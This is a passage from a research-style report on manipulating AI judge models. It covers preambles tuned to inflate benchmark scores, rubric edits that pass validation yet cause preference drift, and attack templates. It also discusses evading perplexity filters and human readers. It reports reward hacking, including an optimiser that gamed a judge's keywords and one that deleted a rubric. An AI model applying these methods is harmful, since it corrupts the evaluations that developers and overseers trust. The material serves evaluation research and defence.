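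Two further tests, called ablations, removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In the first, the preamble writer was asked for general exam advice without seeing the question. Command R7B's score fell from 7.93 to 7.76, and the other two candidates' scores fell by 0.04 and 0.03. In the second, the writer received no instruction and could produce any text. The scores were 7.70, 8.13 and 8.18, and the two Command models still scored well above their plain versions.

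So most of the gain does not depend on advice suited to the particular question. This makes the method easier to use, because a developer could submit a model with general advice in its preamble and not need to run a second model behind it. One of the researchers' writers had produced gibberish, so they also tried random strings of characters as preambles. These did not raise the scores, which shows that training had found something specific in the gibberish, even though a person could see no meaning in it.

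All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment doesn't show how much a preamble tuned against a 2026 judge would raise scores, or whether Command R7B's improvement would carry over to a current frontier model that already sets out its work clearly. The later studies described here use different optimisers, tasks and judges, so they extend the experiment but don't replicate it.

### Swiss law exams

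Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these later tests in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used LEXam, a benchmark of open questions from Swiss university law exams. LEXam gives every candidate model the same preamble, based on how law students approach exam questions. The researchers suspected that advice for students might not suit a language model, so they set out to improve the preamble automatically.

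The optimiser, ProTeGi, tunes the preamble without reinforcement learning. The candidate model answers a set of questions, and a judge scores the answers and comments on them. A language model then examines the answers that scored lower than those given to the same questions under the original preamble, describes what went wrong, and rewrites the preamble accordingly. The best version goes into the next round, for six rounds in total. The final test had 2,541 questions that were not used for tuning.

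The experiment used four candidate models and two judges. Qwen3-32B tended to be a lenient judge, and DeepSeek-V3 was stricter. The table shows the gains over LEXam's own preamble, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Candidate model | Lenient judge throughout | Strict judge throughout | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.45 | 3.40 | 7.17 | 2.31 |
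| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 2.79 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.51 | 4.72 | 3.92 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.97 | 12.06 | 5.77 |

When the same judge guided the tuning and scored the test, the gains ranged from 2.79 to 6.74 points, several times the standard error. Preambles tuned on the lenient judge transferred better. For three of the four candidates, they raised the strict judge's scores more than preambles tuned on the strict judge did.

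Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criticism each judge gave. The strict judge's criticisms concerned things that should not have been in the answer, and the optimiser responded with prohibitions and with rules that fitted particular training cases. The lenient judge's criticisms mainly concerned omissions, which led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis. The explanation is plausible, but there were only two judges, and they differ in size and developer as well as in severity. Each preamble also came from a single optimiser run, and a second run might have found a much better or worse one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure this uncertainty.

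Tuning against several judges at once achieved little. LEXam's official score for an answer is the lowest of three judges' marks. Qwen3-32B, the only candidate tested this way, gained just 0.79 points, and the researchers think the judges' conflicting criticisms gave the optimiser no clear direction. If other candidates also gain little, taking the lowest mark would make a benchmark harder to tune against, though it might also block useful tuning.

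Nobody checked a representative sample of the new answers to see whether they were legally better. The researchers read the ten answers whose scores had risen most and found them more detailed and "legally plausible", but they do not describe blind grading or a check by outside lawyers. All ten answers were longer than the originals, and the judges did not lower their scores for the added length.

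One of the ten looks like a real improvement. LEXam's preamble was so restrictive about which country's law to apply that the model could not reach the correct answer, and the tuned version removed the restriction. The others could reflect better legal analysis, or the longer and more methodical style that judges tend to reward. A reader would learn more from having law lecturers grade a few dozen randomly chosen pairs, without knowing which preamble produced which answer, than from all 2,541 judge scores.

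### Copying the judge's vocabulary

The clearest case of a preamble tuned to a judge model's preferences arose by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation in production, mostly for contract review. In the compliance tests, a human reviewer had recorded whether a clause broke the rules, which words were at fault, and why. An AI agent had to reproduce all three, and a judge model decided whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's.

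The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in identifying faulty clauses did not change. The optimiser had no information about the judge's preference for keywords, but it kept changes that scored well, and adding the terms was an easier way to raise the score than improving the contract review.

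The numbers are rough because the compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each and the pass rates are from single runs. The two percentages also seem to come from different numbers of cases, since 23.1% fits 3 out of 13 and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%.

Wahi also found that the same type of judge failed correct explanations because they lacked an expected phrase. The original score of 23.1% may therefore have been unfairly low, and the new vocabulary may have corrected it. Unchanged precision shows that the agent was no better at finding faults, but precision does not measure the quality of its explanations. The increase is still score inflation because nothing outside the judge confirmed it, though the error in either score is unknown.

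### Cheating or ordinary prompt engineering

Developers routinely use a judge model to choose between prompts, and this can improve the answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Meta and Pennsylvania State University for developers who have no answer key. A judge compares the outputs of two prompts on the same input. The tool concentrates on pairs where it is still uncertain which prompt is better, and creates new prompts by varying the current winner.

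The researchers then tested the chosen prompts on 16 reasoning tasks with known answers. On 13 of them, these prompts produced the most accurate answers, compared with four other approaches that also used no answer key. On a logic task called Web of Lies, accuracy rose from 77% with no added prompt to 94%. This procedure is very close to tuning a preamble for a benchmark, and in this case the answers did improve.

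The method worked because the judge could usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When two prompts led to different answers on Web of Lies, Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct one 85% of the time. On a task about geometric shapes, it did so 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the method often settled on a mediocre prompt. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised that figure to 87% and led to better prompts. Wu and colleagues accept that their method may favour a style the judge scores highly, because it optimises for the judge's ratings of quality.

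A developer could defend a tuned preamble by arguing that commercial chatbots run with a system prompt, so a test without one does not measure the product people use. The developer could also argue that a standard preamble is not neutral, because it may suit one model and hold back another, as the Swiss law case shows. A third defense is that the candidate model writes its entire answer, which includes no claim about the answer's popularity, no citation of an invented book, and no instructions to the judge.

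One objection to tuned preambles is that Alazraki and colleagues optimised only the judge's score, and blind human ratings of Command R7B's answers barely changed. The researchers call the method an attack, and they withheld the trained models that write the preambles to discourage misuse. A leaderboard comparison also misleads readers if one developer has used thousands of judge calls to tune a preamble while the others submitted plain models. When each question gets its own preamble, the entry combines two models, because a second one reads the question and writes instructions for the first. This last objection is weaker because, in the ablations, preambles written without access to the question kept most of the gain.

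Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the score is inflated with whether the developer broke a rule. The contract-review optimiser inflated a score although nobody intended it to. A preamble could make answers much better and still break the rules of a benchmark that requires a standard preamble.

To measure inflation, Wahi suggests tracking the gap between the score being optimised and an independent measure of the task, and checking whether tuning widens it. Using the change in the gap avoids attributing a judge's existing generosity to the preamble. A judge that adds one point to every answer has a large gap, but it ranks the answers correctly and gives a developer nothing to exploit. The independent measure must also be accurate. In one of the contract-review tests, a faulty label marked a correct finding as an error, and the optimiser deleted valid tax rules from the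 agent's instructions to match the label.

Scores from a fresh set of judges can't replace a trusted reference, because agreement among judges rules out a quirk of one model but not a preference they all share, such as one for tidy presentation. Wu and colleagues rescored some of their results with judges from other model families, and took their method's continued advantage over a rival as evidence that the advantage was not an artefact of the original judge. But the preambles that Alazraki and colleagues tuned also kept their advantage with three new judges, even though people saw almost no difference in the answers.

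Removing part of the preamble is a more informative test. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimised preambles on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the candidate had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible objections to each link. A judge model read the whole response and decided which links were valid. Admitting a weakness could lower the score, so the scoring favoured preambles that discouraged honest self-criticism.

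Another language model then deleted only the offending instructions. Across the three tasks, the flawed score fell and a separate measure of what the researchers wanted rose. An evaluator could test a suspicious preamble the same way. If removing an instruction lowers the judge's score but leaves the separate measure unchanged or higher, that instruction was inflating the score. If both fall, the instruction was probably helping.

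The evidence that the test works comes only from favourable conditions. Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimiser to search for exploits, then told the editing model which exploit to look for. Their optimiser also writes in ordinary English. If it produced a string of meaningless characters instead, there would be no instruction to remove, and the evaluator could only compare the answers with and without the whole preamble.

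Whether the developer broke a rule depends on what the benchmark permits and what the developer discloses. A tuned preamble is easiest to defend when the developer discloses it in the entry, competitors could tune theirs too, and the product ships with the same preamble. If the developer tunes a preamble for the leaderboard but releases the model without it, the published score is for a system that customers cannot get.

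## Changing the judge's own instructions

Evaluators usually check a new rubric on a benchmark where people have already recorded which of two answers is better. The rubric passes if the judge agrees with those people at least as often as before. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that an edited rubric can pass this check and still make the judge much worse on the questions it will actually grade. They call this effect rubric-induced preference drift. The edit doesn't change the candidate model or its responses, so inspecting them would not reveal it.

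### What counts as drift

The definition needs two datasets. The benchmark is where the evaluator checks the rubric, and the target domain is where the evaluator then uses it, normally without any labels. Write R for the original rubric and R′ for the edited one. Agr(R; D) is the share of pairs in dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, picks the same answer as the reference labels. An edit causes drift if it meets both of these conditions:

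Agr(R′; target) < Agr(R; target) − τ

Agr(R′; benchmark) ≥ Agr(R; benchmark) − ε

Here τ is the smallest loss on the target that counts as drift, and ε is the largest loss on the benchmark that the evaluator would tolerate. The definition doesn't fix either number. If τ is close to zero, random variation can count as drift, so the evaluator has to set τ above the noise in their own test.

In the clearest case, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, judged which of two responses was safer. The edited rubric raised its agreement with the labels on the benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.686 to 0.706. On the target, a different safety dataset called RMB, agreement fell from 0.826 to 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This meets the definition with ε = 0 and any τ below 0.279. An evaluator who saw only the benchmark figures would have adopted the new rubric as a slight improvement.

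### How the search finds such a rubric

The search treats the judge as a black box and changes only the wording of its prompt. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, does the rewriting.

1. Start with twelve rewritten versions of the original rubric.
2. Run the judge with each version on a sample of labelled pairs from both datasets. Discard versions that lose more than five points of agreement on the benchmark, and keep up to ten of the rest, favouring those with the lowest agreement on the target.
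3. Show DeepSeek-V3 some of the judge's mistakes under each surviving version and ask for a better rubric. The benchmark mistakes are real. The target "mistakes" are pairs that the judge got right, with the labels reversed.
4. Repeat for four rounds, then compare up to 30 candidates on fresh pairs. Reject any that score below the original on the benchmark, and choose the one with the lowest agreement on the target.

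DeepSeek-V3, which rewrites the rubric, is not told that some labels are false. The result looks like ordinary refinement because the model is following instructions to improve the rubric.

The attack requires labelled examples from the target domain. Ding and colleagues gave the search 1,000 pairs for exploration and another 1,000 for the final choice. An honest evaluator with the same pairs could have measured the drift, so the attack works only when the person editing the rubric has target labels that the person approving it lacks.

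### Why a drifted rubric looks good

The original safety rubric gave credit for setting boundaries and pointing the user towards safer alternatives. Under the edited rubric, a plain refusal is the safest reply to a harmful request, and any elaboration is less safe, even an explanation of why the request is wrong. Many people would accept this as a reasonable safety policy, but it differs from the one behind the labels in the target dataset.

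In a smaller example from another pair of safety datasets, the question was "Do you cheat when playing games?" One response said no and explained that cheating is unfair to other players. The other only said no. The reference label and the judge with the original rubric both favoured the response with the explanation. With the edited rubric, the judge chose the bare denial because it engaged less with the premise.

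Ding's team also asked reviewers to compare the edited and original rubrics without knowing which was which. Two language models consistently preferred the edited versions, and human reviewers favoured them too, so reading a rubric is a poor way to find drift. The evidence has some weaknesses, though. Each reviewer made only 30 evaluations per comparison, and one of the two model reviewers, DeepSeek-V3, had written the edited rubrics. Ding's team also told the model reviewers to look for rubrics that avoid a bias towards long answers and penalise any compliance with harmful requests, which is close to what the edited rubrics emphasise.

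The drift carried over to judges not used in the search. With the rubric from the clearest case, agreement on the target fell from 0.822 to 0.605 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and from 0.731 to 0.543 for DeepSeek-V3. Other rubrics transferred less strongly, and on creative-writing questions Gemma's agreement fell by only about two points. When the team repeated the search with a smaller Gemma model as the judge, agreement on the target fell in all twelve combinations of dataset and judge, by between 1 and 21 points.

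### Models trained on the drifted labels

A judge's verdicts often become training data, so the researchers tested how the rubric affects models trained on those verdicts. The judge labelled 20,000 pairs of answers per dataset under each rubric. The researchers then trained two copies of the same model on the results using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two copies' answers to new questions.

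When training and test questions both came from the target domain, the copy trained on drifted labels won 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for safety. It also lost on benchmark questions, although the judge's agreement there had held up. In the safety experiment, it won 33.7% of those comparisons after training on benchmark pairs alone and 23.9% after training on both datasets.

The agreement rate measures how often a judge errs but not in which direction, which probably explains the losses on the benchmark. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs. If one judge's errors are scattered, they mostly add noise to the training, but if the other always errs in favour of the shorter answer, the model learns to be terse. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model gave a one-token answer to a question that needed a brief explanation, and in another it refused harmless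 requests.

Reward models, which are trained separately to score responses, also gave higher scores to the copy trained with the original rubric. But no people rated these answers, so the decline in quality has not yet been checked against a trusted reference.

### Three remedies and where they fail

Ding and colleagues tested three common precautions: few-shot examples, which add correctly judged pairs to the judge's prompt; majority voting, which combines the verdicts of three judge models; and multi-source validation, which requires the rubric to hold up on a second benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points of target agreement Qwen3-14B lost relative to the original rubric. For majority voting, it shows the three-judge panel's loss relative to Qwen3-14B alone.

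| Target domain | No remedy | Few-shot examples | Majority voting | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions (helpfulness) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing (helpfulness) | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB (safety) | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Few-shot examples helped the least. They slightly increased the loss on creative writing, and with Gemma-3-27B as the judge, two examples lowered agreement on everyday questions from 0.583 to 0.512. The examples came from outside the target domain, so they may have illustrated a standard the judge was already applying correctly.

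Majority voting recovered at most 3.7 points, probably because all three judges received the same drifted rubric.

Checking rubrics against a second benchmark was the best of the three remedies in most cases, and roughly halved the loss on both sets of helpfulness questions. It did not help in the worst case, because the rubric that caused the 27.9-point loss also raised agreement on the second safety benchmark, from 0.869 to 0.892, and so passed both checks easily. The test also favored the remedy, because the researchers only chose again from rubrics that the search had already produced. An attacker who knew about the second benchmark could have included it in the search.

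### Drift that nobody intended

Two controls in the experiment weaken the case for treating drift as evidence of sabotage. The benchmark-only control used the same search but aimed only to raise agreement on the benchmark. In the random control, DeepSeek-V3 wrote new rubrics from general guidelines, without feedback on how they performed. The table shows Qwen3-14B's agreement with the labels on each target.

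| Target domain | Original rubric | Benchmark-only | Random | Aimed at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.572 | 0.524 |
| Creative writing | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.562 | 0.545 |
| RMB | 0.826 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.547 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.698 | 0.651 | 0.677 | 0.627 |

Optimising for the benchmark alone lowered agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF by 4.7 points. With 1,000 test pairs, the other changes in that column are small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance, and agreement rose on RMB. The random rubrics lowered agreement by between 2 and 5 points on every target.

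The random-rubric control was not entirely undirected, because the final rubric was still chosen for having the lowest target agreement on the validation pairs. The paper's appendix describes this selection step as common to all methods, so it may have affected the benchmark-only control too. The figures therefore show that ordinary rewriting produces some rubrics that drift, but they probably overstate how far a typical edit would drift.

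The wording of the rubrics doesn't reveal intent either. The rubric aimed at everyday questions rewards concise answers and penalises unrequested detail. One of the random rubrics that lowered agreement does almost the opposite, rewarding depth and additional context.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of accidental drift, from an experiment in which no part of the procedure was intended to do harm. The researchers simulated a judge that scores a shopping chatbot's messages for bias, toxicity and personalisation. As 500 messages arrived in sequence, an optimiser periodically revised the judge's prompt using human scores for the earlier ones. After message 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream.

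Before the change, a method that rewrote only the rubric had cut GPT-5.4-nano's average error to 54% below the original prompt's in one type of stream. Immediately after the change, its error was 8% above the original prompt's, and two other versions of the method were 11% and 12% worse than the unoptimised prompt. Further revisions restored much of the advantage, and by the end of the stream the first version's error was 32% below the original prompt's.

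These figures are medians of three runs on a single benchmark, and Kleinkop and colleagues do not claim to have shown that overfitting was the cause. Some methods that added worked examples to the prompt held up much better. Still, the result is consistent with the benchmark-only control. A rubric fitted closely to past cases can lose its advantage, or do harm, when the cases change.

Wahi saw a similar gap while tuning a judge of code quality. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 directories in the tuning set, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Part of that gap may come from the reference scores, since senior engineers scored only 15 directories and a model calibrated to their scores scored the rest.

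The size of a drop is some evidence of its cause. In the RMB case, searches that used reversed target labels produced losses of 24 and 28 points, while the random control lost 2 and the benchmark-only control gained 2. But an honest evaluator could also see a large drop if the rubric is applied to an unusually different target, and a cautious saboteur could settle for a small one. Establishing intent therefore requires evidence about how the rubric was written.

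### The rubric that an optimiser deleted

Wahi's project also produced a more extreme accident. An early version of the code-quality judge rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The project measured closeness by mean absolute error, the average distance between the two ratings, which was 0.96 for the original prompt.

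One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria or required format, the judge returned unstructured prose that the scoring script could not read. The script recorded a 3 for every quality, as it was written to do for unreadable output, and raised no alarm. The error fell to 0.92, the selection program promoted the empty prompt as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

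A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge's scores, even though it contains no information about the programs being rated. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25, but it still identifies the best program. A script that always records 3 is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5.

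A judge can therefore get a low mean absolute error with scores that barely vary. Checking whether the scores vary, or whether they rank items in the same order as the experts do, would have exposed the empty prompt immediately. Counting unreadable output as a failure would have done the same.

### How the template affects scores and security

The rubric is only part of the judge's prompt. In the RobustJudge study, Li and colleagues divided nine widely used templates into six components:

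- a role, such as "impartial judge"
- an instruction to score or compare
- a request that the judge first write its own answer
- the criteria
- a request for an explanation
- the output format

Only the Arena-Hard template has all six components. Google's template lacks only the request for the judge's own answer, and the plainer Vanilla template has only a role, an instruction and a format.

The researchers tried three hand-written attacks on translation tasks under each of these three templates. They also built a fourth template from Arena-Hard by changing one component at a time and keeping the wording that best resisted one of the attacks. The table shows how often the judge failed to choose the better translation, averaged over the three attacks.

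| Judge model | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 0.6% |

No existing template was the safest for every judge. Arena-Hard gave Llama nearly complete protection but left Mistral more vulnerable than the bare Vanilla prompt did. One attack, which makes the grading look as if it has already finished, succeeded against Mistral 96% of the time under Arena-Hard and 38% under Vanilla. Adding components to a template does not reliably make a judge more secure, and how well a template protects one model is weak evidence of how well it will protect another.

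Li and colleagues conclude that their optimised template consistently beats the others, but it was the best for only three of the four judges. For OpenChat, the model they had tuned it on, the Arena-Hard and Google templates both did better. All four judges are small, older models, and the failure rates include any mistakes the judges would have made without an attack.

Templates change the scores of honest answers too. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) graded the same responses with a minimal prompt that asked only for a score from 1 to 10, and with a detailed rubric. The responses came from five versions of a Llama model on three sets of questions. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detailed rubric lowered all 15 averages by 0.21 to 0.98 points, with one version falling from 7.04 to 6.60. With JudgeLM, a model trained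 for grading, the averages changed by at most 0.22 points in either direction.

These drops differed between versions, so they changed the rankings. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one version ranked last of the five under the minimal prompt and second under the detailed one. On another set, the leader slipped to third. Some of this reordering may be noise, because the gaps between versions were small and Gao and colleagues give no margins of error, but it is still enough to make scores from different templates unsafe to compare.

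The order of the judge's output can also matter. Wahi's team spent four rounds rewriting the code-quality rubric, adding stricter definitions, caps on the score for known defects and step-by-step checks. Exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 46.3%. They then left the rubric unchanged and required the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi argues that when a judge gives its score first, it then writes its reasoning to justify that score. The gain was five more matches among 54 directories in a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

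### Picking the favourable prompt afterwards

Reasonable templates give different results, so an evaluator can try several and publish the one that favours a particular model. Each prompt may be defensible, because the bias comes entirely from choosing among them. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses "prompt hack" for this practice in simulated experiments, where a researcher tries many prompts and reports only the favourable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares it with p-hacking, in which researchers adjust a statistical analysis until the result is significant.

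The largest study of the problem is about labelling text for social science rather than grading chatbots. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published work with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. They distinguish two quantities. Let φ be one reasonable combination of model, prompt and settings, and let L(φ) be 1 if it leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 otherwise.

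Risk = average of L(φ) over all reasonable φ

Feasibility = 1 if at least one reasonable φ gives the wrong conclusion somebody wants, and 0 otherwise

The risk for an honest researcher who picks one combination without looking at the results was about 31% with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Feasibility is measured for someone who can try every combination. When there was no real effect, at least one combination produced a significant result in 94.4% of cases. When there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

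Leaderboards have a similar gap between choosing a judge prompt blindly and choosing the one that gives the highest score. The percentages themselves don't apply, because a significance test turns a small change in labels into a yes-or-no conclusion and an average score does not. Suppose ten reasonable judge prompts give a model scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A prompt chosen blindly is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores will typically be about 0.15 points above the mean. On MT-Bench, that difference would match the whole gain that a tuned preamble gave Llama 3.1 70B, even though the model's answers would not have changed.

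Evidence suggests that the wording of a judge's instructions usually matters little. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges under various designs. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy at deciding whether an answer was correct, and the choice of judge model explained more of the variation than any other factor. Baumann and colleagues likewise attribute less than 1% of the explained variation in the errors they measured to how researchers wrote the prompt. An evaluator who wanted a different result would usually do better to change the judge model than to reword its instructions.

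Wording has more influence when the answers are close. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning, one addressing the judge as "impartial" and the other as "fair and unbiased" with step-by-step instructions. Two judges each compared the answers to ten questions 20 times under both prompts, and the majority verdict changed for 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Baumann's team also found most errors near the threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70%. A change of prompt that has almost no effect on average could therefore still change the result between two nearly equal models, which is where someone would have the most reason to try different prompts until one gave the result they wanted.

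People can select favorable prompts without meaning to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as search and often take a short instruction along with the text. Most of the published scores were above the same model's median score across a range of plausible instructions. Developers may simply have reported the instruction that worked best during development. An evaluator could easily do the same by revising a judge's prompt until the results "look right", especially if they already expect a particular model to win.

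According to Baumann and colleagues, nobody can reliably tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterwards. They recommend that researchers register their configuration in advance and report every combination they tried.

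## Detecting manipulation from the text of the response

Edits and tuned preambles alter the text of the response, unlike a changed rubric. An evaluator can therefore look for signs of them with a perplexity filter, a human reader or a language model. These checks all flag some clean responses too, and none works well against every kind of manipulation.

### Perplexity of a text and of a window

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. A scoring model, usually a small one, goes through the text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x with n tokens:

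PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The text's perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8, as if each token were drawn from 2.8 equally likely options. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for a string of unrelated words. A basic filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

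Averaging over a whole text can hide a short insertion. To use invented numbers, take a 200-token answer with a perplexity of 5 throughout, and append four tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to 5.8. The windowed form calculates perplexity for each run of w tokens and keeps the highest value:

PPL-W(x) = maxⱼ exp( −(1/w) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), with the sum running from i = j to i = j + w − 1

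With w = 10, the last window holds six ordinary tokens and the four strange ones, and its perplexity is about 105.

The windowed filter comes from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the basic and windowed forms on strings found by gradient-based search. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests written in plain English. Both forms caught nearly all of the strings. On average, the basic form also flagged 6% of ordinary user requests and the windowed form flagged 9%, though the windowed figure ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the scoring model.

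Two filters with the same name can behave differently. Alazraki and colleagues use overlapping ten-token windows. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which describes a defence for AI systems that rank search results, uses ten-token windows that don't overlap, so a strange phrase can be split between two of them. If two of the four strange tokens landed in each, the highest window score would be only about 23 instead of 105. The *SCI-Defense* filter also scores only the first 1,024 tokens, so it would miss a phrase at the end of a long response. *SCI-Defense* uses this filter only to catch strings that are not fluent, and relies on other detectors for persuasive text and for claims that contradict an item's recorded rating.

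### One set of responses, a filter and sixteen readers

Alazraki and colleagues used a windowed filter and human readers to compare how detectable edits and tuned preambles are. All the responses were Command R7B's answers to MT-Bench. They set the filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the model's clean responses. They also asked 16 machine-learning experts to label 400 responses as "attacked" or "not attacked". The sample was split evenly between clean responses and six kinds of manipulation, and the experts had a written description of all six.

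| Response | Missed by filter | Flagged by filter | Flagged by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal phrase | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Claimed refinement | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Invented book source | 88% | 12% | 96% |
| Tuned preamble | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Padding | 91% | 9% | 49% |
| Claimed popularity | 93% | 7% | 100% |
| Clean | – | at most 5% | 12% |

The filter reliably detects only one of the five edits. It misses padding and claims of popularity slightly more often than it misses tuned preambles. Alazraki and colleagues call their own method "virtually undetectable" and say that edits to a finished response show high perplexity, but their figures support that contrast only for the universal phrase and, to some extent, for claimed refinement. The evidence that tuned preambles are harder to detect than edits comes mainly from the human readers.

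The expert readers had an advantage with four of the edits because they had been told the templates. Every invented citation had the same format, inside double square brackets. Every refined answer came after an earlier draft and a request to polish it. A reader who didn't know the templates might mistake an invented book for a real one, but a short script that searched for them would probably have done as well as the experts. Padding follows no template, and the readers flagged only about half of the padded responses.

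Splitting 400 responses seven ways leaves about 57 per group, so the 14% for tuned preambles and the 12% for clean responses correspond to roughly eight responses and seven. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. The experiment shows that readers miss most tuned-preamble responses, but it is too small to show that they do no better than chance.

Alazraki and colleagues also report that detection rates barely varied between readers, and they take this as a sign that detection depends on the manipulation rather than the reader. This evidence is weak because each reader labelled only 25 responses, with three or four of each kind.

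Both checks covered only one candidate model. The researchers did not report filter or reader results for the answers that followed the study's strangest preambles, the repetitive or meaningless ones written for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why a tuned preamble leaves so little trace

Most of the edits add words that the candidate model would not have written at that point, such as four obscure words from a search or a remark about the answer's own popularity. With a tuned preamble, the candidate model generates every token itself, and mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. A scoring model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too. The scoring model never receives the preamble, so an unreadable preamble can raise the perplexity only if it makes the answer less fluent.

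The same reasoning helps to explain the results for edits, since perplexity separates fluent text from strange text, whether or not someone edited it. Padded answers are also the candidate model's own writing, and the filter flags only 9% of them. A claim of popularity is an ordinary English sentence. The filter catches a third of the responses with claimed refinement, which may be because the fixed request between the two drafts interrupts the text, even though the candidate wrote both drafts.

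A tuned preamble changes the layout of a response. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3. Without a preamble, Command R7B named a formula, filled in a matrix and gave the wrong answer, 7. With a tuned preamble, it worked through numbered steps under headings, from "Identify Triangle's Vertices" to "Conclusion", and gave a different wrong answer, 10.

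Nothing in the second answer looks deliberately added, because many chatbots set out their work this way. The change is obvious only when the two answers are compared, and an evaluator normally sees just one. A reader who checked the arithmetic would find the mistake, but the plain answer is wrong too, so the mistake is not a sign of manipulation.

### Edits that read like ordinary writing

Edits made by a language model can be just as hard to notice. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns which style changes raise a particular judge's scores. The program picks one of eight kinds of change, a second model rewrites the answer to make that change, and the judge's score guides the next pick. Within 25 attempts per answer, the program raised scores from five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on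 a 9-point scale.

Style control, the statistical correction for length and formatting, hardly reduced these scores. Yang and colleagues report that the edits also evaded several detectors, including one that examines the judge's written explanations. A language model rated most edited answers as keeping more than 90% of their original meaning, and the researchers conclude that people would not easily notice the changes.

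Unlike Alazraki and colleagues, they did not test that conclusion on readers. Measuring similarity of meaning is a poor substitute for such a test, because padding is also meant to preserve meaning and readers still flagged half of it. The gains are also partly luck, since the program keeps the best of many scores from a somewhat random judge. But simple rewriting with the same number of attempts gained less, so luck doesn't explain all of the gains.

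Perplexity filters do little against fluent rewriting in AI search, where website owners reword pages so that a language model will rank them higher. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested a GPT-2 filter on pages reworded without changing the facts. The filter removed eight manipulated pages from the top five results across the test set. Four others moved up to take their places, and 341 remained, a net reduction of about 1%. This replacement happens only in rankings, but the filter's failure to recognise fluent rewriting would matter just as much when a judge scores single responses.

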